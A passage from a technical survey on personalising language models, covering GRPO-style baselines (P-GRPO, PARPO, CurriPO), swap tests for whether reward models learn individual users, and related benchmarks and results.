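3. If there are no matching responses, generate them with a model that already does the task well. CARD's group model scored little better on headlines than a model with no personalisation, which makes it harder to tell whether the contrast was personal. Where possible, generate several candidates and choose pairs by how well they suit the user, as GAP-DPO does.

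4. If the only option is unmatched texts by other people, use a loss that corrects for overlap and start with random users. Try far users next, since C-BPO gained most from them, but also try far users who write about the same subject to check that the gain isn't just from topic. Tune α again for each group, and expect near users to need a higher value.

5. Start with no more auxiliary texts than target texts. Ma and colleagues' results support a higher ratio only when the target user's history is long.

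6. Judge the final model with at least one measure that played no part in choosing the pairs. GAP-DPO chose pairs by ROUGE and led on ROUGE for book reviews, but plain DPO beat it there on METEOR.

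## Group averages as baselines in reinforcement learning

The contrastive methods in the last two sections divide texts into preferred and rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses during training, a reward function scores them, and training makes the responses that score above a baseline more probable. The baseline can come from the user's own scores, from similar users' scores or from everyone's, so other people's data can also affect a personalised model through the baseline.

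### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 method first used to train models in mathematics, takes its baseline from the model's other responses to the same prompt. The model writes G responses, and each gets a score R. GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

A = (R − mean of the G scores) / (standard deviation of the G scores + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four responses score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.071, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last response more probable and the first less probable.

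For each word, GRPO calculates ρ, the word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. It then maximises the average of:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.2, raising the probability of a word with a positive advantage by more than 20% brings the model no further gain. The KL term penalises drift from the reference model, as in RLHF.

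### What a shared baseline does

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that a model may score well for users who want concise answers and poorly for those who want highly technical ones. They give an example in which the model's scores average 0.8 for one cluster of users and 0.3 for another.

Suppose the clusters are the same size and their scores have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05. Pooled, the scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.262, most of which comes from the gap between the clusters. A response that scores 0.35 for someone in the second cluster then has two very different advantages:

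pooled: (0.35 − 0.55)/0.262 = −0.76
within the user's own cluster: (0.35 − 0.30)/0.05 = +1.0

The pooled baseline discourages this response even though it scores higher than usual for that user. It also encourages a response that scores 0.7 for a user in the first cluster, even though that score is lower than usual for them.

The harm is smaller than these signs suggest. Subtracting the same number from the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the expected update, because the model can't make all its responses more probable at once:

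Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

A worse response for the same user, scoring 0.25, has a pooled advantage of −1.14. Over many samples, training therefore still favours the response that scores 0.35. The wrong centre mainly adds noise. (Clipping can upset this result, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments ρ stayed between 0.95 and 1.05, so clipping almost never took effect.)

The wrong scale has a more lasting effect. A difference of 0.1 between two scores becomes a difference of 2.0 in advantage under the second cluster's own statistics, but only 0.38 under the pooled ones. For the first cluster, the difference in advantage falls from 1.0 to 0.38. Pooling weakens the learning signal from both clusters, and from the second about twice as much.

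### When GRPO mixes users

If a prompt describes one user and that user's reward function scores every response to it, ordinary GRPO compares the responses only with each other, so it doesn't mix scores from different users. Scores do mix if the developer puts responses scored for different users into one group, which can happen when the prompt doesn't identify the user, or if the developer normalises scores over a whole batch of prompts.

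Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about which version they criticise. Their diagram shows a batch-wide average, but their algorithm samples each group of responses for one preference and one prompt. Their numerical example, which also doesn't mix preferences, has three groups of users whose responses pass a test 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. With pass rate p, the average size of a GRPO advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), or 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 for the three groups. They conclude that GRPO lets the group with the 50% pass rate dominate and that their method corrects this.

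But if all of a group's prompts have the same pass rate p, the group's long-run mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The example already uses these values, so their method would produce the same 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0.

GRPO's group average and a baseline from past scores give noticeably different advantages when GRPO samples few responses. With eight responses and a 90% pass rate, there is a 43% chance that all eight pass. GRPO then gives each one an advantage of zero and learns nothing from that prompt, while a baseline from past scores gives each one an advantage of 0.33.

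### P-GRPO: a baseline from the cluster's history

Wang and colleagues' method, Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO), first assigns each user to a cluster. For each cluster, it stores the number of scores so far, their mean and a running sum from which it calculates their standard deviation, so it doesn't need to keep the scores themselves. When the model writes a group of responses for a user, P-GRPO adds their scores to the cluster's statistics and calculates:

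A = (R − μ_cluster) / (σ_cluster + ε)

P-GRPO uses the current batch's statistics until a cluster has enough scores for a stable estimate. The rest of the update is the same as in GRPO.

The new advantage is related to the GRPO advantage as follows, where μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the current group of responses:

A_P-GRPO = (σ_G/σ_cluster) A_GRPO + (μ_G − μ_cluster)/σ_cluster

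Suppose a cluster's past scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the responses to an easy prompt average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A response that scores 0.38 is below average for this prompt, so GRPO gives it −1.0. P-GRPO compares it with the cluster's past scores instead and gives it 0.4 × (−1.0) + 2.0 = +1.6. The 2.0 is the same for every response to the prompt, so it mostly adds noise that GRPO's baseline would have removed. The first term may be more useful. GRPO scales even trivial differences between responses to the same size, while P-GRPO shrinks them when they are small relative to the spread of the cluster's past scores.

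P-GRPO also gives old scores as much weight as new ones, so its baseline lags behind when the model improves. If a cluster's first 1,000 scores average 0.3 and its next 1,000 average 0.5, the baseline is 0.4. A response that scores 0.45 then has a positive advantage, although it is below the recent average. Wang and colleagues regard this lag as a useful signal of progress.

### Results for P-GRPO

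The first test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people. The model received a user's age group, gender, occupation and recent films, and had to pick which of four films the user watched next. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for valid formatting. The ten clusters were based on age group, gender and occupation.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters. For comparison, the table includes VPL, which infers each user's preferences with an encoder.

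| Method | Source of the baseline and scale | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current group of responses | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| Stratified GRPO | Same cluster in the current batch | 73.7% | 11.2 |
| P-GRPO, one cluster | Everyone's past scores | 73.0% | 10.1 |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters | Same cluster's past scores | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| VPL | – | 75.3% | 23.2 |

Cluster statistics worked better when they came from past scores than from the current batch. P-GRPO, which uses past scores, was two points more accurate than Stratified GRPO, which uses the current batch. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rare clusters, which may have too few responses in a batch to estimate a standard deviation. Keeping a separate history for each cluster also helped, since accuracy was only 73.0% with a single history for everyone.

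P-GRPO was the only method whose improvement over GRPO was statistically significant (p = 0.009, compared with 0.054 for VPL). This doesn't show that P-GRPO was better than VPL, which scored only 0.4 points lower. P-GRPO's smaller gap between clusters is a clearer advantage over VPL, but the version with one cluster had a slightly smaller gap. Elsewhere, the paper gives different accuracies on what appears to be the same four-way test (63.8% for GRPO and 65.8% for P-GRPO), without explaining the discrepancy.

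The other three tests involved writing. In one, seven invented personas reviewed songs in their own styles. In another, Goodreads users reviewed books. In the third, which used the music dataset KGRec, the model described the next song a user would play. These tests included GDPO (Group Distributional Preference Optimization), which trains on preferred and rejected texts with a DPO loss that depends on the user's group. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

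| Task and model | GDPO | GRPO | P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, Qwen3-8B | 0.566 | 0.608 | 0.627 |
| Personas, Gemma-2B | 0.530 | 0.604 | 0.613 |
| Goodreads, Qwen3-8B | 0.499 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| Goodreads, Gemma-2B | 0.401 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| KGRec, Qwen3-8B | 0.385 | 0.434 | 0.465 |
| KGRec, Gemma-2B | 0.251 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

P-GRPO's gains over GRPO were small, and its ROUGE-L was slightly lower than GRPO's on Goodreads with both models. GDPO's low scores are hard to interpret because GRPO and P-GRPO used ROUGE as their training reward and GDPO did not. Two language models acting as judges chose P-GRPO's outputs over GRPO's in 67% to 75% of comparisons on Goodreads but only 50% to 56% on KGRec.

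The Goodreads result provides little evidence about differences between people. The dataset has no user profiles, so Wang and colleagues used each review's star rating as its cluster. Someone who gave one book five stars and another book two would have reviews in two clusters.

None of these tests shows that P-GRPO's gains come from keeping different users' rewards separate. If the GRPO baseline compared responses within each prompt, as the equations state, it wasn't mixing users' rewards in the first place. The gains could instead come from a steadier estimate of the rewards' scale. An experiment could check this by keeping GRPO's mean for each prompt and replacing only its standard deviation with the cluster's.

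### PARPO: a baseline from the user's own past

PARPO (Personalized Anchor Reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization) replaces the cluster's history with an individual user's. Zhang and colleagues designed it for agents that plan and use tools. If two people ask for a day trip in Tokyo, one might want museums and the other anime shops, but both need a route that works. PARPO therefore gives each plan one reward for general quality and another for how well it suits the user.

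The quality reward goes through ordinary GRPO. For the personal reward, PARPO keeps a moving average m and variance v of each user's past rewards, giving recent ones more weight. It then calculates:

baseline b = max(mean of the current group, m − γ√v)
personal advantage = (R − b) / (√v + ε)

The margin γ√v sets how far below the user's past average the baseline can fall. The final advantage is a weighted sum of the quality and personal advantages.

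Suppose four plans have personal rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the user's past rewards average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With γ = 1, the baseline is the larger of the group average (0.4) and the user's past average minus one standard deviation (0.5). Subtracting this baseline and dividing by the user's standard deviation gives advantages of −2, −1, −1 and 0. GRPO would encourage the best plan, but PARPO doesn't, because this user usually gets better ones. If the four plans had averaged 0.7, the user's history would have affected only the scale. Taking the larger of the two numbers stops the baseline from falling too far below the user's past average, although the paper describes the rule as stopping it from rising too far above.

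The paper's theory also includes a baseline that combines the user's past average with the average for similar users. The implementation that Zhang and colleagues tested instead uses the average for the current group of plans, so similar users don't affect the baseline.

### Does PARPO reduce bias?

Zhang and colleagues argue that GRPO's advantages are biased because it uses a mean and standard deviation pooled across users. They define the error as the distance from an ideal advantage that uses the user's true mean and standard deviation for that request. For the version with similar users, they prove that the error in the personal advantage is at most:

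(|μ_similar − μ_user| + δ + margin) / (σ_user + ε)

Here δ is the error in estimating the user's true mean from their past average. The bound is small if similar users have similar averages and the user's history is reliable. According to the paper, PARPO improves on GRPO when grouping similar users removes more variation than the other two terms add.

This argument compares upper bounds on error, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. If GRPO's error can be at most 1.0 and PARPO's at most 0.6, the actual errors could still be 0.2 and 0.5. The argument also assumes that GRPO averages rewards across users. When all the plans in a group are for one user and one request, their average reward already estimates that user's mean for that request, although the estimate is noisy if the group is small.

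A long history doesn't necessarily make δ small. If a user's rewards average 0.8 for music requests and 0.4 for travel requests, and the two are equally common, the past average settles at 0.6, which is wrong by 0.2 for both. However, a baseline error that is the same for every plan biases the advantages without changing the expected update.

The experiments support the method better than the proof does. On ETAPP, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks for 16 user profiles, a language model scored agents for procedure, personalisation and proactivity. The full system with a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.771 out of 1. Replacing PARPO with GRPO lowered this to 0.723. Keeping the two separate rewards but removing the user's past average gave 0.725, so nearly all the benefit depended on that average. (The paper calls this last variant "GDPO-style", after a different method with the same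 initials as the one above.)

Other users influence PARPO's personal reward because part of it comes from a model that, much like CoPL, learns from a graph of users and the items they chose. The model splits each user's vector into an "interest" part, for personal taste, and a "conformity" part, for following the crowd. Zhang and colleagues intend the interest part to learn more from unpopular items and the conformity part to learn more from popular ones.

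As written, however, the loss can't do this. It adds −log of the popularity weight to each example's loss, and that term doesn't depend on anything the model learns, so it has no effect on the gradient. The ablations are also puzzling, because removing the whole reward model lowered the ETAPP score only to 0.760, while removing just the interest part lowered it to 0.719 and removing just the conformity part lowered it to 0.721.

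### Other users' rewards as a curriculum

An accurate personal reward and a good baseline don't help if the model never produces a response that the user likes. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) addresses this problem with CurriPO, which trains for easier users first and uses the results as starting points for harder ones. Kim and Choi tested it on two simulated robots, with scripted users who preferred particular speeds, energy use or heights, and left language models to future work.

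Suppose a user wants a robot to run at a speed of 5, and their satisfaction is e^(−d²), where d is the difference between the robot's speed and 5. At a speed of 1, satisfaction is about 0.0000001, so the learner can barely detect small improvements. At a speed of 4, satisfaction is 0.37 and improvements are easy to detect. A policy (the rule that controls the robot) trained for someone who wants a speed of 4 is therefore a much better starting point.

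CurriPO begins with a separate reward model for each user and one untrained policy. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run every saved policy briefly and score its behaviour with every user's reward model. Each score becomes a percentile relative to a fixed collection of behaviours.
2. Find each user's best percentile among the saved policies, and set aside users whose best is below the 60th.
3. Choose the remaining user with the lowest best percentile. Start from that user's best saved policy and train it on their reward model, with a KL penalty for moving far from the starting point.
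4. Save the new policy alongside the old ones.

A new round can start from any saved policy, so the curriculum branches towards different kinds of user. The process stops when every user has reached the 90th percentile or the training budget runs out. Each user then receives the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest.

With 100 users and noise-free preference labels, average satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 was:

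| Task | Separate training for each user | CurriPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed | 0.352 | 0.512 |
| HalfCheetah, speed and energy | 0.227 | 0.319 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.309 | 0.415 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.142 | 0.280 |

CurriPO took 1.6 hours, compared with 22 for separate training, because it didn't need a training run for every user. Most of the improvement went to users whose preferred behaviour was far from the untrained robot's. In the first task, the worst-served user's satisfaction was 0.235 with CurriPO and 0.001 with separate training. CurriPO had the highest satisfaction for the worst-served user in 15 of 16 settings, although in some of them it was still below 0.1.

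Training separately for longer didn't help the hardest users. In a smaller test with 12 users, satisfaction for a target speed of 5 was still 0.001 after 3.2 million steps, while CurriPO reached 0.445. Visiting the same intermediate users in random order gave 0.128, so starting from other users' policies helped, but the order mattered more. Letting users in the separate-training baseline choose from everyone's finished policies raised average satisfaction by less than 0.04 in every setting.

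These users suit a curriculum unusually well, because their preferences vary along one or two continuous scales and Kim and Choi excluded combinations that were hard to achieve. A language model can already write many kinds of answer at the start, so the method seems most likely to help with language when a user wants something the model almost never writes.

### Poor clusters and users who fit none

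P-GRPO depends on assigning users to suitable clusters. When Wang and colleagues replaced half of the MovieLens cluster labels with random ones, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.3%, and with entirely random labels it fell to 72.0%. Random clusters should all have about the same statistics as the whole population, so the run with entirely random labels should match the 73.0% from using one cluster. The one-point difference suggests that gaps of about this size between runs may be noise.

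Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.1% with 5 to 25 clusters and fell to 74.1% with 50. The gap between the best and worst clusters rose to 27 points with 50 clusters, which the paper attributes to some clusters having too little data. Some of that rise could be chance, since the gap is usually wider among many small clusters than among a few large ones.

The criteria for a suitable cluster differ here from those in earlier sections. P-GRPO uses clusters only to centre and scale the scores, and each response is still scored for the individual user. People with opposite tastes can therefore share a cluster without harm if their scores have similar averages and spreads, while two people with the same tastes may need different clusters if one gives much lower scores. Clustering users by demographics or preferences accounts for these differences in average and spread only indirectly.

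If a user whose scores average 0.3 is placed in a cluster that averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, responses that score 0.35 and 0.25 have advantages of −4.5 and −5.5. The better response still has the higher advantage, but training strongly discourages both, and the difference between their advantages is half what it would be in a suitable cluster. The cluster's average accuracy could hide this problem, because most of its other members would be well served.

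PARPO avoids the problem by using the user's own history, but a new user has none. A system could start with the cluster's statistics and rely more on the user's own as scores accumulate, although neither paper tests this. In CurriPO, a user whose tastes differ greatly from everyone else's may never reach the 60th percentile, in which case the method would never train on that user's reward model. Ordinary GRPO needs neither a cluster nor a history when every response in a group is written and scored for one user, so it is a sensible default for users who fit no cluster.

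## Testing whether the model has learned the user

A personalised model can beat its baseline without learning anything about the user. Training on one journalist's headlines also teaches a model how to write headlines in general, and a reward model fitted to one user's choices also learns what most people like. To separate this general learning from learning about the user, researchers can change whose data the model uses and keep everything else the same. If the score barely changes, the model has mostly learned the task.

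### A swap test with numbers

Suppose a method fits a set of reward weights for each of three users. The table gives the percentage of each user's unseen choices that each set of weights predicts correctly.

| Choices made by | Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Chloe's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 | 66 | 69 |
| Ben | 65 | 70 | 66 |
| Chloe | 70 | 67 | 71 |

People's own weights predict 71% of their choices on average, and other people's weights predict 67.2%. Suppose also that the original reward model predicts 62% before any training on this data, and that a pooled model trained on everyone's choices predicts 70%. The personalised method then beats the original model by 9 points, of which 8 come from training on the task and only 1 from fitting weights to each person.

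Swapping the weights lowers the score by 3.8 points, more than the 1 point gained over pooling, because the model then predicts Ana's choices using preferences peculiar to Ben. The swap therefore tests whether the model's predictions depend on having the right user, and the comparison with the pooled model tests whether that dependence improves them. If the personal part of the weights were pure noise, people's own weights and swapped weights would score the same, and both would probably score below the pooled model.

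### Splitting a user's weights in two

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built the comparison with a shared model into the reward model itself. Their method, RBD, uses the same weighted sum of shared features as PReF and LoRe, but it divides each user's weights into a population part and a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

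In the earlier example, Ana's weights of (1.0, 0.2) would split into a population part w̄ of (0.3, 0.5) and a deviation δ_u of (0.7, −0.3). Training penalises large deviations more heavily than a large population part, which favours storing shared preferences in w̄. Setting every δ_u to zero after training gives all users the same reward model, and the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the deviations contributed.

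Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to features from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. From Community Alignment, they used data on 200 people, with a median of 225 choices each. RBD predicted about 67% of unseen choices, 3 points more than the existing reward model and 6 points more than LoRe. Removing all the deviations changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the whole improvement came from the population part. Without this test, RBD's improvement over either baseline could have been mistaken for evidence that personalisation worked.

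They checked several other explanations. The heavy penalty might have flattened the deviations, but removing it made no difference. Some people might have supplied too few choices, but users with more than 200 or 250 choices gained nothing either. They also fitted a deviation for each of 60 new users while keeping everything else fixed. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Choices from the new user | Existing reward model | Population part only | With a fitted deviation |
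|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

Fitting a deviation never helped. The losses with few choices are about as large as their error margins, so they are weak evidence that fitting one did harm.

On PRISM, as on Community Alignment, the weights fitted to a user predicted that user's choices no better than the weights fitted to another user picked at random. PRISM's test set has a median of 15 choices per person, so one choice changes a typical person's accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. But across all 15,754 test choices, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.4 points if the choices are independent, so the test could have detected an average benefit of a point or two. It could easily have missed a benefit confined to a few people.

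### Could the method have found personal preferences?

A null result is informative only if the method can detect personal preferences when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues therefore simulated 60 users, each of whom liked some qualities of a response and disliked others. All of them judged the same pool of responses. If each user had judged responses written specially for them, a model could have appeared personalised by learning to recognise tailored responses in general, without distinguishing between users.

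The simulated users disagreed strongly. For 37% of distinct pairs, at least one user preferred the first response and another preferred the second. On one split of the data, a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of choices, another user's weights predicted 58%, and the user's own weights predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, users' own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than other users' weights, compared with a difference of about zero on the real datasets.

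The second check used PRISM's real responses. Eldagla and colleagues chose one direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it, and added an artificial one, positive for half the users and negative for the other half. With 15 pairs per user, RBD's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to detect a preference of this kind.

The artificial preference was very strong, though. Even at the weaker of the two strengths in the results table, it was half as long as a typical difference between two responses' embeddings. These embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so such a difference normally extends only about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length along a random direction, and the added signal was about 30 times that size. Real tastes are likely to be weaker and to involve several qualities at once, so this check doesn't show that RBD would find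 them.

RBD was also worse at identifying simulated users than at predicting their choices. Eldagla and colleagues compared each user's learned reward direction with the true directions of all the users, and counted a match if the closest was the user's own. Only about half the users matched, although this is well above the 9% expected by chance with 11 users.

A model can predict choices accurately and still match users poorly. Suppose Ana's true direction is at 0°, Ben's is at 26°, and the model's estimate for Ana is at 16°. The estimate is closer to Ben's direction, so it counts as a mismatch. But if the differences between responses point equally often in every direction, the estimate still predicts 91% of Ana's choices. This error may be tolerable in a system that only has to rank responses, but it matters more if someone uses the weights to describe what Ana wants.

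Eldagla and colleagues caution that their null results concern what RBD can recover with these features, this type of model and the available data, and do not show that individual preferences are absent. A weighted sum of the 8-billion-parameter model's features could miss a quality that the model doesn't represent, or a preference that applies only to certain subjects.

### Why PReF found a benefit on PRISM

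PReF's results on PRISM seem to contradict this, but they were measured against a different baseline. After five answers, a judge preferred PReF's responses to unpersonalised ones about 77% of the time. The unpersonalised responses came from a model that may not have learned even what PRISM's users have in common, so some of PReF's wins could have come from the shared part of its reward. RBD's deviations, by contrast, had to improve on a population part fitted to the same people.

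The metric and the data were different too. A language model judged PReF's responses, whereas Eldagla and colleagues counted correct predictions of real people's choices. PReF also beat a pooled reward model, but on PRISM data with simulated users' choices added. Simulated users apply their assigned preferences more consistently than people do, which makes those preferences easier to learn. Both results could therefore be correct.

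Test results also depend on how much users disagree. Dong and colleagues compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets and found that performance differed by up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagreed. A null result on one dataset therefore shouldn't be generalised to a population whose users disagree more strongly.

Dong and colleagues also found that personalisation could worsen safety by up to 20%. A swap test wouldn't reveal this, because it measures only how well a model fits people's preferences. To detect it, a developer would need to test every user's model on the same set of harmful requests before and after personalisation.

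### When a shortcut works for every user

Eldagla and colleagues found an extreme example of a high score that had nothing to do with users. LoRe's released code formatted the preferred response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the preferred response by choosing the one without brackets, and accuracy reached about 98%. When they formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to 59%, no better than the existing reward model. They report that the LoRe researchers, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy with LoRe's published accuracies to this problem.

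LoRe's scores on PRISM, 60% in the comparison by Lee and colleagues and 63% in the one by Cai and colleagues, show no sign of the error. A swap test would have exposed the error, because the brackets reveal the answer whichever user's weights the model applies.

### Swapping users when choosing a response

The same question arises when a system generates several responses and picks one for the user. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write 64 candidates for each prompt, with the user's profile in its context. They then scored the candidates with a small network that used the model's internal representations of the request, the profile and the response. They trained it to predict each candidate's ROUGE-L score against the text the user wrote.

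One study compared its method with several personalised reward models, including VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe, on the task of explaining why a product or place suits a user. The data came from Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews. Each competing method received labelled comparisons from up to eight of the user's past interactions.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao then gave each user another user's fitted parameters or context. For every trained method, including their own, this changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008. The differences between methods were much larger. On Amazon, LoRe scored 0.250 and GPO, which takes the user's labelled examples as context, scored 0.269. That gap is more than 20 times the largest change from swapping users, so GPO's lead must come mainly from something other than information about the individual user.

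Ma, Zhang and Zhao attribute the result to how the candidates were produced. The model wrote them with the user's profile in its input, so the personalisation may have happened before any scoring. A scorer then only had to judge which candidate was closest to the user's own text, and apparently the same way of judging worked for every user.

This explanation is plausible, but the swap tested only the scorers. To test the candidates, one could generate them with another user's profile and leave the scorer unchanged. If ROUGE-L fell, the personalisation would have come from the profile. If ROUGE-L didn't fall, neither stage would have learned much about the user.

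On Amazon, the small network beat the best general-purpose reward model by 0.048, 60 times the largest swap effect. Ma, Zhang and Zhao describe it as having learned which candidate is closest to what the user would have written. The swap result suggests instead that it learned what these explanations usually look like, which is useful for the task but is not knowledge of a particular user.

Swapping users might also change many of the selected responses without changing the average score, if the new responses were better for some prompts and worse for others. Reporting how often the selected response changed would distinguish a scorer that ignores the user from one that uses the user's data without benefit.

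### Replacing records with matched ones

Swapping one user's records for another's can overstate how much a model has learned about the user when the two write about different subjects. If a beekeeper's emails replace a tax lawyer's, the model will probably do worse on the lawyer's next email, but much of the drop may come from the change of subject. A fairer test replaces each of the lawyer's emails with someone else's email on a similar subject.

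*Less Is Personal* uses this control to train and test ENOUGH, a method that decides which of a user's past records to put in the prompt. For each record, it finds three replacements by other people that match it on task, content, relevance to the current request, length and, where possible, date. For a headline, the matching uses the article but ignores the headline, because matching on headlines would remove the difference in style that the test is meant to measure.

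The method then calculates how much each record raises the log-probability of the text the user actually wrote, averaged over its tokens (words or word fragments). Suppose this average is −2.00 without the record and −1.94 with it, a gain of 0.06. With each of the three replacements in turn, it is −1.97, −1.95 and −2.02, so the gains are 0.03, 0.05 and −0.02. The method counts the negative gain as zero so that a harmful replacement doesn't inflate the user-specific gain. Subtracting the replacements' average gain, (0.03 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.027, from 0.06 leaves a user-specific gain of 0.033. A little under half of the record's gain therefore came from its being a relevant example, regardless of who wrote it.

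The table gives the measured gains over an empty profile for different kinds of records.

| Records in the prompt | Gain per token | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 100% |
| Other people's, matched | 0.024 | 59% |
| Contexts paired with the wrong actions | 0.018 | 44% |
| Random other people's | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 12% |

A gain of 0.041 per token makes a ten-token headline 51% more probable. Swapping the whole profile removed 88% of this gain, whereas using matched records removed only 41%, leaving the headline 27% more probable. The difference between the two losses probably reflects subject matter and relevance more than personal style, so the 88% figure probably overstates how much of the gain was personal.

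Even the 41% may be too high. ENOUGH selected the user's records for their expected usefulness to the request, but matched the replacements only on their observable features. The best of 20 candidates will usually beat a similar record that wasn't selected for usefulness, even if both are by the same person. Selecting the replacements in the same way from other people's records would make the comparison fairer.

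The matching also introduces a bias in the other direction. It found three suitable replacements for 87.5% of records and excluded the rest, which may include the most unusual records and therefore those most likely to be personal. The paper makes no causal claim about user identity and describes the result only as the effect of replacing records for one fixed model.

The control would work for trained adapters such as OPPU's too, if a researcher trained the comparison adapter on matched texts by other people.

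### A benchmark that withholds the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to remove general quality from the comparison. It uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset of personal questions, each with a rubric listing what the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model is correct if it ranks the first answer higher.

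None of the models tested, the newest from early 2026, scored above 76%. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The style classifier uses only how often common function words such as "the" and "of" appear in an answer.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the profile and rubric | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

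Ma, Gao and colleagues obtained the 76% figure without showing the reward models anything about the user. They made this the default on the grounds that such models had not learned to handle profiles. A model without that information can succeed only when the user wants what most people would want. The benchmark's main results therefore measure how far general preferences go towards satisfying individuals, which seems to be quite far, rather than how well the models personalise.

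Some of that success may have other causes. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, but on society and culture, answers that followed the rubric averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.30 for those that avoided it. The style classifier's accuracy is also well above 50%, though it doesn't exceed 65%. Ma, Gao and colleagues take this limit as evidence against a shortcut through style, but several of the reward models scored little above 65% themselves. The classifier did have an advantage, because it was trained on part of the benchmark.

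Putting the user's profile directly into the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. For reward models trained to personalise, adding the profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The highest accuracies in these comparisons, 69% to 71%, came from the smaller base model with a plain Bradley–Terry reward and no profile.

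Comparing results with and without a profile is still a weaker test than swapping in another user's profile, because any additional text can change how a model scores an answer. A swap would keep the format the same and change only the person. The rubrics can be swapped too. A model that prefers the right answer under Ana's rubric should often change its preference under Ben's.

### From scoring responses to writing them

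A reward model that distinguishes between users must also help a language model write responses that suit each user. Ma, Gao and colleagues tested this with six reward models. They used each one to choose among 16 responses from a small language model, and separately to train the small model by reinforcement learning. A larger model then judged the resulting responses against the users' rubrics.

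The reward models' accuracy predicted the quality of the final responses poorly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.26 when the reward models were used to choose among responses and 0.37 when they were used for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean the same order. The least accurate reward model, at 54% on average, produced the second-best responses in both tests. Ma, Gao and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a language model, and it did better than two earlier benchmarks. But with only six models, correlations this small could easily be due to chance.

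*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found a similar problem when reward models guide generation word by word. Reward-model accuracy had a Kendall correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 with how well the guided system could tell preferred responses from rejected ones. If there are no ties, the two measures rank a pair of methods in the same order 54% to 66% of the time. Methods whose accuracies differed by 20 points produced text of almost the same quality when compared with what users had written.

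A study of product recommendations offers one explanation of how personal information can get lost. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a language model to recommend the next item a user would buy. The reward came from a separate scorer that had learned from many users' purchases and stayed fixed during training. They split each score into the item's average over users and the current user's deviation from it:

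r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Suppose a popular shampoo scores 5.0 on average across users and a beard oil scores 2.0. Ben's scores are 4.6 for the shampoo and 4.0 for the beard oil. The shampoo earns the higher reward, although Ben likes it less than the average user does and likes the beard oil much more. Subtracting each item's average from Ben's score gives −0.4 for the shampoo and 2.0 for the beard oil, which reverses their order. GRPO's usual baseline can't change the order, because it subtracts the same number from every item in a user's group.

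The table shows results for Amazon beauty products, with 15,750 test users. The second column gives the number of different items that were the top recommendation for at least one user. The hit rate is the share of users whose next purchase was among their ten recommendations.

| Reward used in training | Different top items | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 8.5% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.5% |
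| Full score | 837 | 8.4% |
| Item averages only | 32 | 3.2% |
| User's deviations only | 1,830 | 8.1% |

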